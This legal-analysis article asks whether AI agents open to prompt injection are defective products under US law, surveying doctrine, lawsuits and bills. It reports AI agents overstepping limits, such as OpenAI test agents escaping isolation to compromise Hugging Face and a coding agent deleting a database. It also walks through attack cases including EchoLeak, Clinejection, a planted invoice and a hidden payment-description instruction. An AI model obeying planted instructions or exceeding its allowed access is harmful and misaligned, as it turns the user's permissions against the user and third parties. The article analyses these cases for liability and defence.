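# When an AI Agent Open to Prompt Injection Is a Defectively Designed Product

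## How an AI agent comes to obey a stranger's text, and what a design defect is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside material and take actions for a user. People use agents to sort mail, fill in web forms, write code and pay for things. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction when its developer meant it to be treated as data. The agent then acts for the attacker, with the user's permissions.

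Product liability law makes the maker or seller of a product pay for harm that a defect in it causes. Whether an agent that strangers can redirect counts as defective depends a good deal on where the weakness comes from. It might be one programmer's mistake, which a patch would fix, or a result of how all such models work.

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the security company Preamble privately reported the attack to OpenAI in May 2022, and that the independent researcher Simon Willison named it that September. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions planted in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never accessed. A maker sued in 2026 will find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

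### From a request to an action

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system built on a language model that can plan and take actions toward a goal over many rounds. Such a system has a model, a context, some tools and a loop that connects them.

The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. On its own it produces only text. Its context is the text it receives each time it runs, which software assembles from the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools have returned. A tool is an ordinary program outside the model, such as one that searches an inbox. When the model's output has the form of a tool request, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again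 on the longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces a final answer.

Agents can run this loop with nobody watching. Shapira and colleagues gave theirs email accounts and kept them running day and night for two weeks. The software was set to wake each agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist, but the wake-ups often failed. The agents answered routine mail on their own and passed suspicious messages to their owners. Files holding each agent's instructions went into its context on every turn, and the agent could edit those files. Stored text of this kind can prolong an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a case in which a planted instruction got into the saved "memories" of the ChatGPT desktop app, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

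Suppose a mail assistant sold to small businesses can read the owner's inbox, send messages in the owner's name and pay invoices from a linked account. The owner asks it to deal with the overnight mail, and the software adds the text of five emails to the model's context, after the owner's request. Four are ordinary. The fifth looks like a supplier's invoice but contains a planted instruction, invisible on the owner's screen, to pay a certain account and forward the firm's recent letters from its bank. If the model then outputs a payment request, the surrounding software executes it as it would any other well-formed request from the model. This can happen without a stolen password or any unusual action by the owner.

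Criminals already send emails much like the fifth one. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice-fraud campaign that the firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The messages carried invoices for around $88,000, claimed to come from the target company's founders or chief executive, and went mostly to financial controllers. Each message also contained a hidden instruction, placed beneath the text meant for the controller, for any agent that read the mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security firm, found phishing emails aimed at human readers and AI assistants at once.

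### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes them into its own query, where the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, in which they fix the structure of the command first and then add the user's text as data that the database never executes. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

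David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point to security professionals in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* says that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". The mail assistant's model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can help by putting labels around the email, but the model receives those as tokens too. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The classical form of this flaw can be fixed, but David C thinks this one probably can't be, and that developers can only reduce how often the model is tricked and how much damage results.

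Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the same word gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Now imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal vectors and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

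P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 0 when they have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible observer still errs one time in a hundred, and the error vanishes only if there is no overlap.

The proof has two further steps. First, untrusted text enters the same computation that determines which tool the model calls. Second, finite training cannot guarantee the same behaviour across the endless ways of encoding the same content. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working wholly inside this shared pipeline can guarantee that it will prevent every prompt injection.

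For legal purposes the theorem is narrower than it sounds, because it rules out a guarantee against injection but does not establish how often attacks succeed. It would hold for a model that followed one planted instruction in a million or half of them. The overlap is certain only for the initial vectors. Pant and colleagues assume it for the later ones, which the surrounding text has already altered, and cite successful attacks as support. They also list designs to which the result does not apply: separate processing of trusted and untrusted text, hard barriers between the two inside the model, or an outside program that decides which tool calls to allow. Product liability law does not require perfection. The test concerns feasible alternatives, and the outside program needs no new kind of model.

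### Which failures count as injection

In indirect injection, which threatens the mail assistant, the instruction sits in material that the model reads for someone other than the attacker. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the tool. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, Bush and Gray's July 2026 alert for lawyers, gives an example of direct injection from an American lawsuit. The medical information company OpenEvidence alleged that its competitor Doximity had queried OpenEvidence's system in ways meant to make it reveal its confidential instructions. If the allegation was right, the victim was OpenEvidence, the company that ran the system.

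A user who jailbreaks a model persuades it to break its provider's rules, for instance to obtain content that the provider forbids. The user wants the result, and a maker sued over it can point to the user's own misuse. The owner of the mail assistant has misused nothing, so indirect injection is a clearer case for a product liability claim.

An inbox makes direct and indirect attacks harder to tell apart, since anyone with the address can write to the agent. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes complied when people other than their owners simply asked, without any hidden text. An email like that is best classed as an indirect attack, because the model receives it as material its user wanted it to read.

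Agents also cause harm without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI was testing agents internally with some safeguards reduced. The agents got out of their isolated environment through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A mail assistant that misreads a genuine invoice and pays it twice is a smaller example. An engineer may not care much whether an attacker was involved, since a limit on payments works whatever caused the bad request. A court will care, because in an injection case a criminal's act comes between the maker and the harm.

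### Three conditions for serious harm

A hijack, or successful injection, can do little harm. If the mail assistant could only write summaries, the planted instruction would at worst produce a misleading one. Serious harm requires three things together: untrusted content, access to something valuable, and a way to act or to send data out. Willison (2025) calls the data-theft version of this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had seen it in about a dozen products before the best-known case came to light. Bush and Gray conclude that removing any one of the three reduces or eliminates the worst outcome, even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

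Each removal makes the assistant less useful. If it cannot pay bills, the owner has to pay them by hand. If it reads mail only from known contacts, it misses new customers and is still exposed when an attacker takes over a contact's account. If it never sees a stranger's text, it can do little of a mail assistant's job. David C suggests a rule that partly avoids this problem: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. A stranger may not pay the firm's bills, so the assistant may not pay them while it is processing a stranger's email. But many invoices come from near-strangers, and the owner bought the product partly to pay them.

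The third condition, a way out, can also be met through the customer. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of the assistant in the app of Bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer account two cents, with an instruction planted in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message, which the customer had good reason to trust because it appeared in the bank's own app.

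### Documented cases

Willison was writing about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot gather internal information and send it to a server the attacker controlled. The attack worked without any click if the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot used that email in answering. It could in principle expose anything Copilot could read for that employee, including stored files and Teams messages. The attack got past Microsoft's existing filter for injected instructions, its filter for outgoing links and its list of approved web domains, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out in *EchoLeak*.

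Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of it on June 11. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft said it knew of no attack on customers, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability record, lists exploitation as "none". Customers could hardly have checked for themselves, because a successful attack would have looked to them like a broken image at most. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, was even harder to trace. The data left from the provider's computers, so the user's machine and the employer's monitoring might hold no record of it. A plaintiff would need the provider's logs to prove what happened.

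In February 2026 a hijack reached the public. Cline, a popular AI coding tool, used a bot built on Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports. On February 9 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could plant an instruction in a report, exploit a chain of further weaknesses, and take control of Cline's software releases. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that somebody did this eight days later. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line program also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at roughly 4,000.

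Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the stolen credential the same day. According to the AI Incident Database, it called the extra software non-malicious and said it had found no evidence that user data was exposed. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline also removed the bot's workflow. The developers who received the unwanted software had never interacted with the bot that let it in.

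In May 2026, an attacker sent a coded public message on X that led two agents, xAI's Grok and the cryptocurrency agent Bankrbot, to transfer three billion tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker addressed the agents openly, so this was closer to direct injection.

Bankr, the company behind the wallet, says that about 80% of the funds came back and that the rest is in dispute. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder also said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it, which makes it hard to say whose loss this was. Bankr then stopped replies on X from triggering actions and added optional limits on who can give the agent orders, TodayOnChain reports.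 Cline and Bankr both responded by limiting what a stranger's text could trigger, without waiting for a model that could not be fooled.

### Three kinds of defect

American law sorts product defects into three kinds. The standard statement of this scheme is the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that many courts follow, though not all do, and not on every point.

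- A **manufacturing defect** exists when one unit departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The textbook case is a soda bottle with a crack in the glass.
- A **design defect** is a danger present in every unit because of how the maker designed the product.
- A **warning defect** exists when the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Courts usually judge this by comparing the product with a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the harm without unacceptable expense or loss of usefulness.

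A hijack is not a manufacturing defect, because every customer has the same model with the same tendency to be hijacked. A plaintiff could still argue that the maker intended the mail assistant to serve its owner, and that it departed from this design when it followed a thief's instructions. The randomness in these models helps that argument a little, since the same email may hijack an agent on one run and fail on the next, much as one bottle in a batch bursts. But a hijack on one run does not show that the customer received a faulty copy.

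Some flaws in agents look more like manufacturing defects. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the browser extension Claude for Chrome failed to check whether a click came from the user or from another extension. That looks like a mistake in carrying out a design, but it too was in every copy, so a court might well treat it as a design defect. Prompt injection exploits the way the model does its job, which is to read and respond to everything in its context, so it can't be traced to a missing line of code.

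Warnings are poorly suited to this danger because the owner cannot see the planted instruction. An owner who is warned that the assistant may follow orders hidden in emails can do little about it except not use the product for email.

That leaves design, and an agent's design includes much more than its model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits in the software around it. David C goes further and says a language model may be the wrong basis for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The maker of the mail assistant may be unable to ensure that the model never obeys a stranger's email. But the maker chose to let the model that reads the email also make payments, without asking the owner, to accounts the owner has never paid before.

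## Whether an agent is a product, who made it and which losses count

Before a court asks whether that choice made the design defective, the owner of the mail assistant must prove that the assistant is a product, that the defendant is a company that can be held liable for it, and that product liability covers the kind of loss the owner suffered. The claim fails without all three, however bad the design was. The last is likely to be the hardest to prove, because most hijacks take money or information without harming people or objects.

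### Whether an agent is a product

Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way to tangible property. Services do not count, even commercial ones (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Software fits this definition awkwardly. A mail assistant is intangible, and its owner probably rents it by the month from a company that runs it on its own computers.

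Bexis (2023), writing from the defence side, argues that both the Second and the Third Restatement confine products to physical things. The American Law Institute reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) that a piece of software fell outside section 19. The program scored defendants' risk to help New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. The court reasoned that nobody distributed the program commercially and that it offered only information and guidance. Neither reason applies well to a mail assistant, which a company sells and which pays bills.

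Other courts look at the purposes of product liability. New York's highest court has refused to draw a bright line and weighs factors such as the defendant's control over the design and its greater ability to know the dangers. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that mass production should be the main consideration, because one flaw then reaches many people. The Third Restatement draws on commercial law that treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. On this approach, a mail assistant sold to thousands of businesses is a product, while an agent tuned on one law firm's files to imitate that firm's work may be a service.

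Courts also separate things from ideas when deciding what counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by likening them to a physical instrument.

A federal district court in Florida applied this distinction to an AI company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character A.I., an app in which users talk with chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She complained partly of what the chatbots had said to him and partly of how the company had built the app. She alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed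 the characters with human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The judge reasoned that although the conversations may have done the harm, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

This ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties settled in January 2026, so no trial or appeal tested it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks early wins like this one may turn out to be false hope for plaintiffs.

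A New York trial court was more cautious in *Nazario v. ByteDance Ltd* (2025). A 15-year-old had died while riding on top of a subway train, and his mother alleged that TikTok and Instagram had flooded him with videos of such stunts that he had not looked for. The judge let her product liability and negligence claims go ahead but put off the question of product or service until the parties had exchanged evidence on how the algorithms worked. He took that approach from a trial ruling in a case about a mass shooting in Buffalo. Four weeks later, a state appeals court reversed the Buffalo ruling in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

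The appeals court did not decide whether social media platforms are products. It relied mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. In July 2026, *Brief for Office of the New York State Attorney General* (2026) urged New York's highest court to reverse and to hold that platforms can be products when the complaint is about their design.

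The maker of a mail assistant might also invoke Section 230, since someone else wrote the planted instruction. The New York Attorney General cites federal decisions in which courts asked whether the duty comes from the defendant's role as a publisher. The owner's complaint is that the assistant made a payment in response to the fifth email, and a duty to control payments has little to do with publishing.

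In March 2026 a California jury in the K.G.M. trial found Meta and Google liable for harm to the mental health of a woman who had used their platforms as a child. She argued that the companies had built features such as algorithmic recommendations, autoplay and likes to keep people using the platforms, and that her resulting addiction had contributed to her illness. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) presents the verdict as a framework for design-defect claims and notes that the companies plan to appeal. But according to Bloomberg Government's *NY TikTok Addiction Case Hinges on State's Standing to Sue*, the judge had already ruled that social media platforms are not products and let the case go to trial as a negligence claim. The verdict is therefore a precedent for challenging how software is designed, but not for treating it as a product.

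A plaintiff can evidently win even if the agent is not a product. But a plaintiff suing in negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and cannot rely on the consumer-expectations test instead. For design claims, the difference from product liability is smaller than it sounds, because the risk-utility test also depends on what a reasonable maker would have done. According to a comment in the Third Restatement that New York's highest court has quoted, what counts as a product now matters less in design and warning cases. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. That would leave plaintiffs with negligence.

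### Acting and speaking

An agent that takes actions should be easier to class as a product than a chatbot. In *Garcia* the plaintiff had to separate the app's design from its words because the words had done the harm. When the mail assistant pays a thief, the loss comes from the payment, not from anything the assistant said to someone. The assistant should also be easier to class as a product than the aeronautical chart, because a pilot reads the chart and then decides what to do, while the assistant acts without anyone making that decision.

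*Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) may be the nearest precedent. A Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for making drivers take their eyes off the road to answer its queries. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it. Sharkey stresses the court's further reasoning that Lyft was best placed to control the risk. The same is true of a company that decides which payments an assistant may make unasked.

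One decent reply from the maker is that an agent does work people otherwise buy as a service. Courts have long exempted accountants and travel agents from strict liability, and an agent that does bookkeeping or reserves flights does much the same job. But the exemption is for human judgment. One California court described a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance", and when an agent sends money in response to an email, nobody at the software company reads the email first.

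Another argument against treating an agent as a product is that no two customers get the same thing. A California state court accepted a version of this argument in litigation against social media companies, reasoning that product liability assumes a static product, while each user's experience of a platform differs. An agent varies even more, since its behaviour depends on the owner's mail, settings and stored notes. The New York Attorney General answers that the challenged features are the same for everyone even if the content is not. That answer fits agents well, since every copy of the mail assistant can pay without asking the owner.

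Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, also concludes that today's agents resemble traditional products, mainly because developers are best placed to find and fix the dangers. Some hijacks still cause harm through ideas rather than things, which makes a product claim harder. A customer who lost money by believing the phishing message from Bunq's banking assistant would have been harmed by persuasion, much as the mushroom hunters were. That customer would have to argue that the defect was letting a stranger's payment description control what the bank's app displayed.

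### Which company to sue

An agent usually depends on the work of several companies. Suppose one trained the model, another built a mail assistant around it, and a third runs the payment service that the assistant calls. An accounting firm uses the assistant on its clients' mail, and a planted instruction causes the assistant to send a client's money to a thief.

The company that built the assistant is the obvious defendant. It sold the finished product, connected the model to the inbox and the bank account, and decided when the assistant must ask permission. If the company is solvent and can be sued, the client may not need to sue anyone else.

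The model developer supplied a part. Section 5 of the Third Restatement covers makers of parts, and the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted it in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Komatsu had supplied presses for a microwave-oven factory. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything interrupted the beam. Another company laid out the line to the factory owner's specifications and put a robot inside the beam at the last press, so the curtain there had to stay off. Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

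Under section 5, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The component maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The limit exists because a supplier would otherwise have to inspect products it had no role in developing. According to a comment to section 5, building a part to the buyer's specifications is not substantial participation, and neither is technical service or advice by itself.

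The client would argue that a model that follows instructions in strangers' text is defective in itself, because the weakness is there whatever the model is connected to. Sharkey thinks that developers who disclaim responsibility for products built on their models may still be liable for a defective component. The developer would reply that the same model is nearly harmless in a program that only writes summaries, and that the danger came from the builder's decision to connect it to a bank account. This reply is strong for a general-purpose model, but weaker if the developer advertised the model for unattended payments or if the model was much easier to hijack than its competitors. If all models on the market were about equally easy to hijack, a court would have more reason to look at what the builder did with this one.

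Substantial participation depends on how closely the companies worked together. Selling access to a model and publishing a manual would probably not be enough, but sending engineers to help decide what the assistant may do without approval might well be. In *Garcia*, the court let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component maker. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character A.I., and had supplied computing services that the product could not have existed without. The court added that merely using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have made Google a supplier. It gave the computing services more weight than the comment to section 5 suggests they deserve, so a plaintiff might try the same argument against a cloud company that hosts somebody else's agent.

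None of this matters when the developer sells the agent itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's Deep Research and Anthropic does with Claude for Chrome, because the developer is then the maker of the finished product.

A component rule also protects the payment service. The Tennessee court discussed an earlier case in which a worker fell into a pit that his employer had left around a furnace. The furnace heated metal as it should, and the judge refused to call it defective for failing to protect the worker from a danger that somebody else had created. A payment service that carries out a valid request from an authorised account is in a similar position. It would be more exposed to liability if its own tool were faulty, for instance if the tool failed to enforce a spending limit that the builder had set.

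The accounting firm uses the assistant but doesn't sell it, so the client would ordinarily have to sue the firm for negligence or breach of contract. Herbosch argues that users should answer for harm when they understood a system's risks and went ahead anyway, and that their responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. A firm that knew the assistant could pay strangers without being asked, and still gave it clients' bank details, has a weak defence. The builder may also try to blame a firm that turned down an optional safeguard, as makers of industrial machines have done. American law generally treats a business that sells a bought-in agent under its own name as if it were the manufacturer.

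### Stolen money, leaked data, deleted files and injuries

Section 1 of the Third Restatement makes sellers of defective products liable for "harm to persons or property". The economic loss rule generally excludes purely financial loss. In the leading case, *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court considered claims over turbines that had failed at sea on four oil supertankers, damaging only themselves. The companies that had chartered the ships sought more than $8 million for repairs and for income lost while the ships were out of service.

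The Court unanimously refused to let them recover in tort. It reasoned that when a product damages only itself, the buyer has lost the benefit of a bargain, which is a matter for contract law. A commercial buyer can negotiate a warranty, pay less for a product without one, or insure against the loss. Tort law is meant for the risk of injury, which people cannot be expected to bargain over. *East River* was a maritime case, so it does not bind the states, but most of them apply some version of the rule.

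**Stolen money** is the most likely serious loss from a hijacked mail assistant. An owner who paid one of the $88,000 invoices described earlier would argue that the money was property separate from the assistant, and that *East River* therefore does not apply. The maker would answer that a bank balance is only a debt the bank owes its customer, and that nothing physical was damaged or destroyed. The maker probably has the stronger argument in most states.

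Many courts also apply the economic loss rule to negligence claims, so suing in negligence does not always avoid the problem. In 2008 the Third Circuit, applying Pennsylvania law, used the rule to reject a bank's negligence claim against a retailer after thieves stole card data from the retailer (*Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club*). In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a narrower view of the rule in *Dittman v. UPMC*. It let a medical centre's employees sue for purely financial loss after criminals stole their personal data and used it to file false tax returns, because their employer's duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. A hijack victim in Pennsylvania would rely on *Dittman*, and the agent's maker would argue that any duty it had came from its contract with the owner.

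**Leaked data.** When a hijacked assistant forwards the firm's bank letters, the firm still has the letters but has lost their secrecy. That loss is not a bodily injury and is hard to describe as damage to property. It may later lead to fraud or a lost deal, but that harm is mostly financial. A plaintiff will usually do better with privacy law or a duty like the one in *Dittman*. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, two of the best-documented injection vulnerabilities, threatened this kind of loss, which product liability barely covers.

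**Deleted files.** The plaintiff has a better argument here, because the files are not part of the agent. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), the Supreme Court held that equipment a ship's first owner added after buying the ship was separate property, and a customer's files look similar. Kumar and colleagues mention an AI coding agent that deleted a company's entire database and its backups in 2026. No attacker was involved, but a planted instruction could cause the same damage.

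Courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether data counts as property for this purpose. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a power cut had physically damaged computers when it wiped their programming (*American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro*). The Fourth Circuit held in 2003 that data and software are not tangible property (*America Online v. St. Paul Mercury*). A good deal of money depends on the answer, because a plaintiff who proves damage to other property can also claim the resulting financial losses, such as income lost while the business was shut.

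**Physical injury.** A hijacked agent that controls a heating system or a hospital's drug orders could hurt somebody, and product liability plainly covers such injuries. None of the hijacks described earlier injured anyone.

The economic loss rule is hardest to justify for people who were not party to the sale. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *East River* depends on a buyer who could have bargained for protection. The accounting firm's client never saw the assistant's terms of sale, and a supplier whose letters leaked from the owner's inbox may not know that the assistant exists. The owner can at least sue for breach of warranty, within any limits the maker wrote into the contract. European law is more generous to claimants on both software and lost data, as a later section explains.

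### Lawsuits over agents that nobody attacked

OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity was aimed at the alleged attacker, whereas a hijacked user would be suing the agent's maker.

The prominent suits of autumn 2026 concern agents that caused trouble with no attacker involved. In September a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court over the July attack on Hugging Face. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health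 database.

These cases are unlikely to settle much about prompt injection. The November plaintiffs are seeking a court order under California's law against unfair business practices, so they need not prove that an agent is a product or that product liability covers their kind of loss. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not sold them, whereas product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products. The defendants also had no criminal to blame. The November complaint could still help an injection plaintiff, because it alleges that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. Evidence of that would make it harder for any of them to call a hijack unforeseeable.

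An August 2026 ruling is also of limited help. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a federal appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had broken the federal computer-intrusion statute by entering customers' accounts. Unlike a hijacked agent, those agents were acting for the customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

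### What legislators have changed and might change

California's AB 316, which is already law, prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. According to the Independent Tribune, the statute leaves other defences open, including that the defendant's conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. It therefore does little for the victim of a hijack, because the maker of the mail assistant would blame the thief rather than the assistant. AB 316 also does not change product status or the economic loss rule.

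The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by creating a federal product liability claim against the developers and deployers of AI systems. A plaintiff using it would not have to win the argument about section 19. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes how the bill treats deployers, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI product for personal or commercial purposes. A deployer could be liable as a developer after substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. A deployer might also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment from the developer. These rules could hurt the accounting firm, but the developer could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited its liability to the firm.

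The bill would also let a court infer a design defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not "solely the result of other causes". In a prompt injection, a thief's email is one cause of the hijack, but not the only one if the assistant was allowed to make payments.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, senators of both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They were concerned about misuse and attacks by rogue agents. If users were liable as well as makers, a business whose agent was hijacked might itself be sued.

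The most detailed proposal is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The bill has no force until a state enacts it. It treats a frontier model as a product even if the model is intangible and the developer delivers it as a service. Its definition of a frontier model covers models that can work across several domains and could cause death or other grave harm if they ran without human control. A mail assistant built on a small specialised model might fall outside that definition.

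The bill would largely reverse the component-parts rule for these models. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt engineering would not count as alterations, nor would any type of deployment contemplated in the developer's own documentation. For example, a developer whose manual explains how to connect payment tools would struggle to argue that connecting them altered the model. The builder and the deploying business would be jointly liable with the developer to the extent that each contributed to the harm, and the developer could not use a contract to make them cover its share.

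When a court decides whether a model is defective, it must consider whether the safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention", and the listed examples of circumvention include jailbreaking and prompt injection. A successful hijack would therefore be evidence of a defect but would not prove one by itself. The wording has a drawback for injection victims because the safeguards it lists, which are guardrails, refusals and output filters, are all meant to stop the model from misbehaving, while the mail assistant's worst feature was its freedom to pay strangers. A separate factor, whether a person could approve each action or step in before the harm was done, would help a plaintiff more.

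The bill also requires developers to keep logs of model behaviour for at least six years, and lets a court draw conclusions against a developer that cannot produce them. That would help the victim of a flaw like ShadowLeak. But the Future of Life Institute did not define "harm". Unless a state defined it when enacting the bill, its courts could still apply the economic loss rule. The owner who paid a thief $88,000 could then have no product liability claim, even if the product was defective and the owner sued the right defendant.

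## The consumer-expectations test

An owner who gets past those obstacles still has to prove that the design was defective. One way is to show that the assistant was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is attractive to the victim of a hijack because, where it applies in California, the maker may not respond with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Evidence that nobody knows how to build a model immune to injection would therefore help the maker little. The two sides will therefore argue most over whether the test applies.

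### The test and its limits

The test comes from section 402A of the Second Restatement, which dates from 1964. Cantu's *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* reproduces the rule, which makes the seller of a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to users or their property liable for the physical harm that results. Under comment i to the section, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would contemplate, given the knowledge common in the community. In the drafters' example, good butter is not unreasonably dangerous even if it leads to heart attacks, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil is.

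Ray Barker, the claimant in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. The jury found for the manufacturer after the judge told them that liability required a product "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The Supreme Court of California reversed, partly because jurors might think those words excused any product that was no more dangerous than people expected. It held that a design is defective if the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. A design is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, a second test that the next section covers.

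The court traced the first branch to warranty law, under which a maker who puts a product on the market implies that it will do its job safely. A claimant can often rely on circumstantial evidence without identifying the specific flaw. That would help an owner who can show that money left the account after a stranger's email arrived but cannot examine the model.

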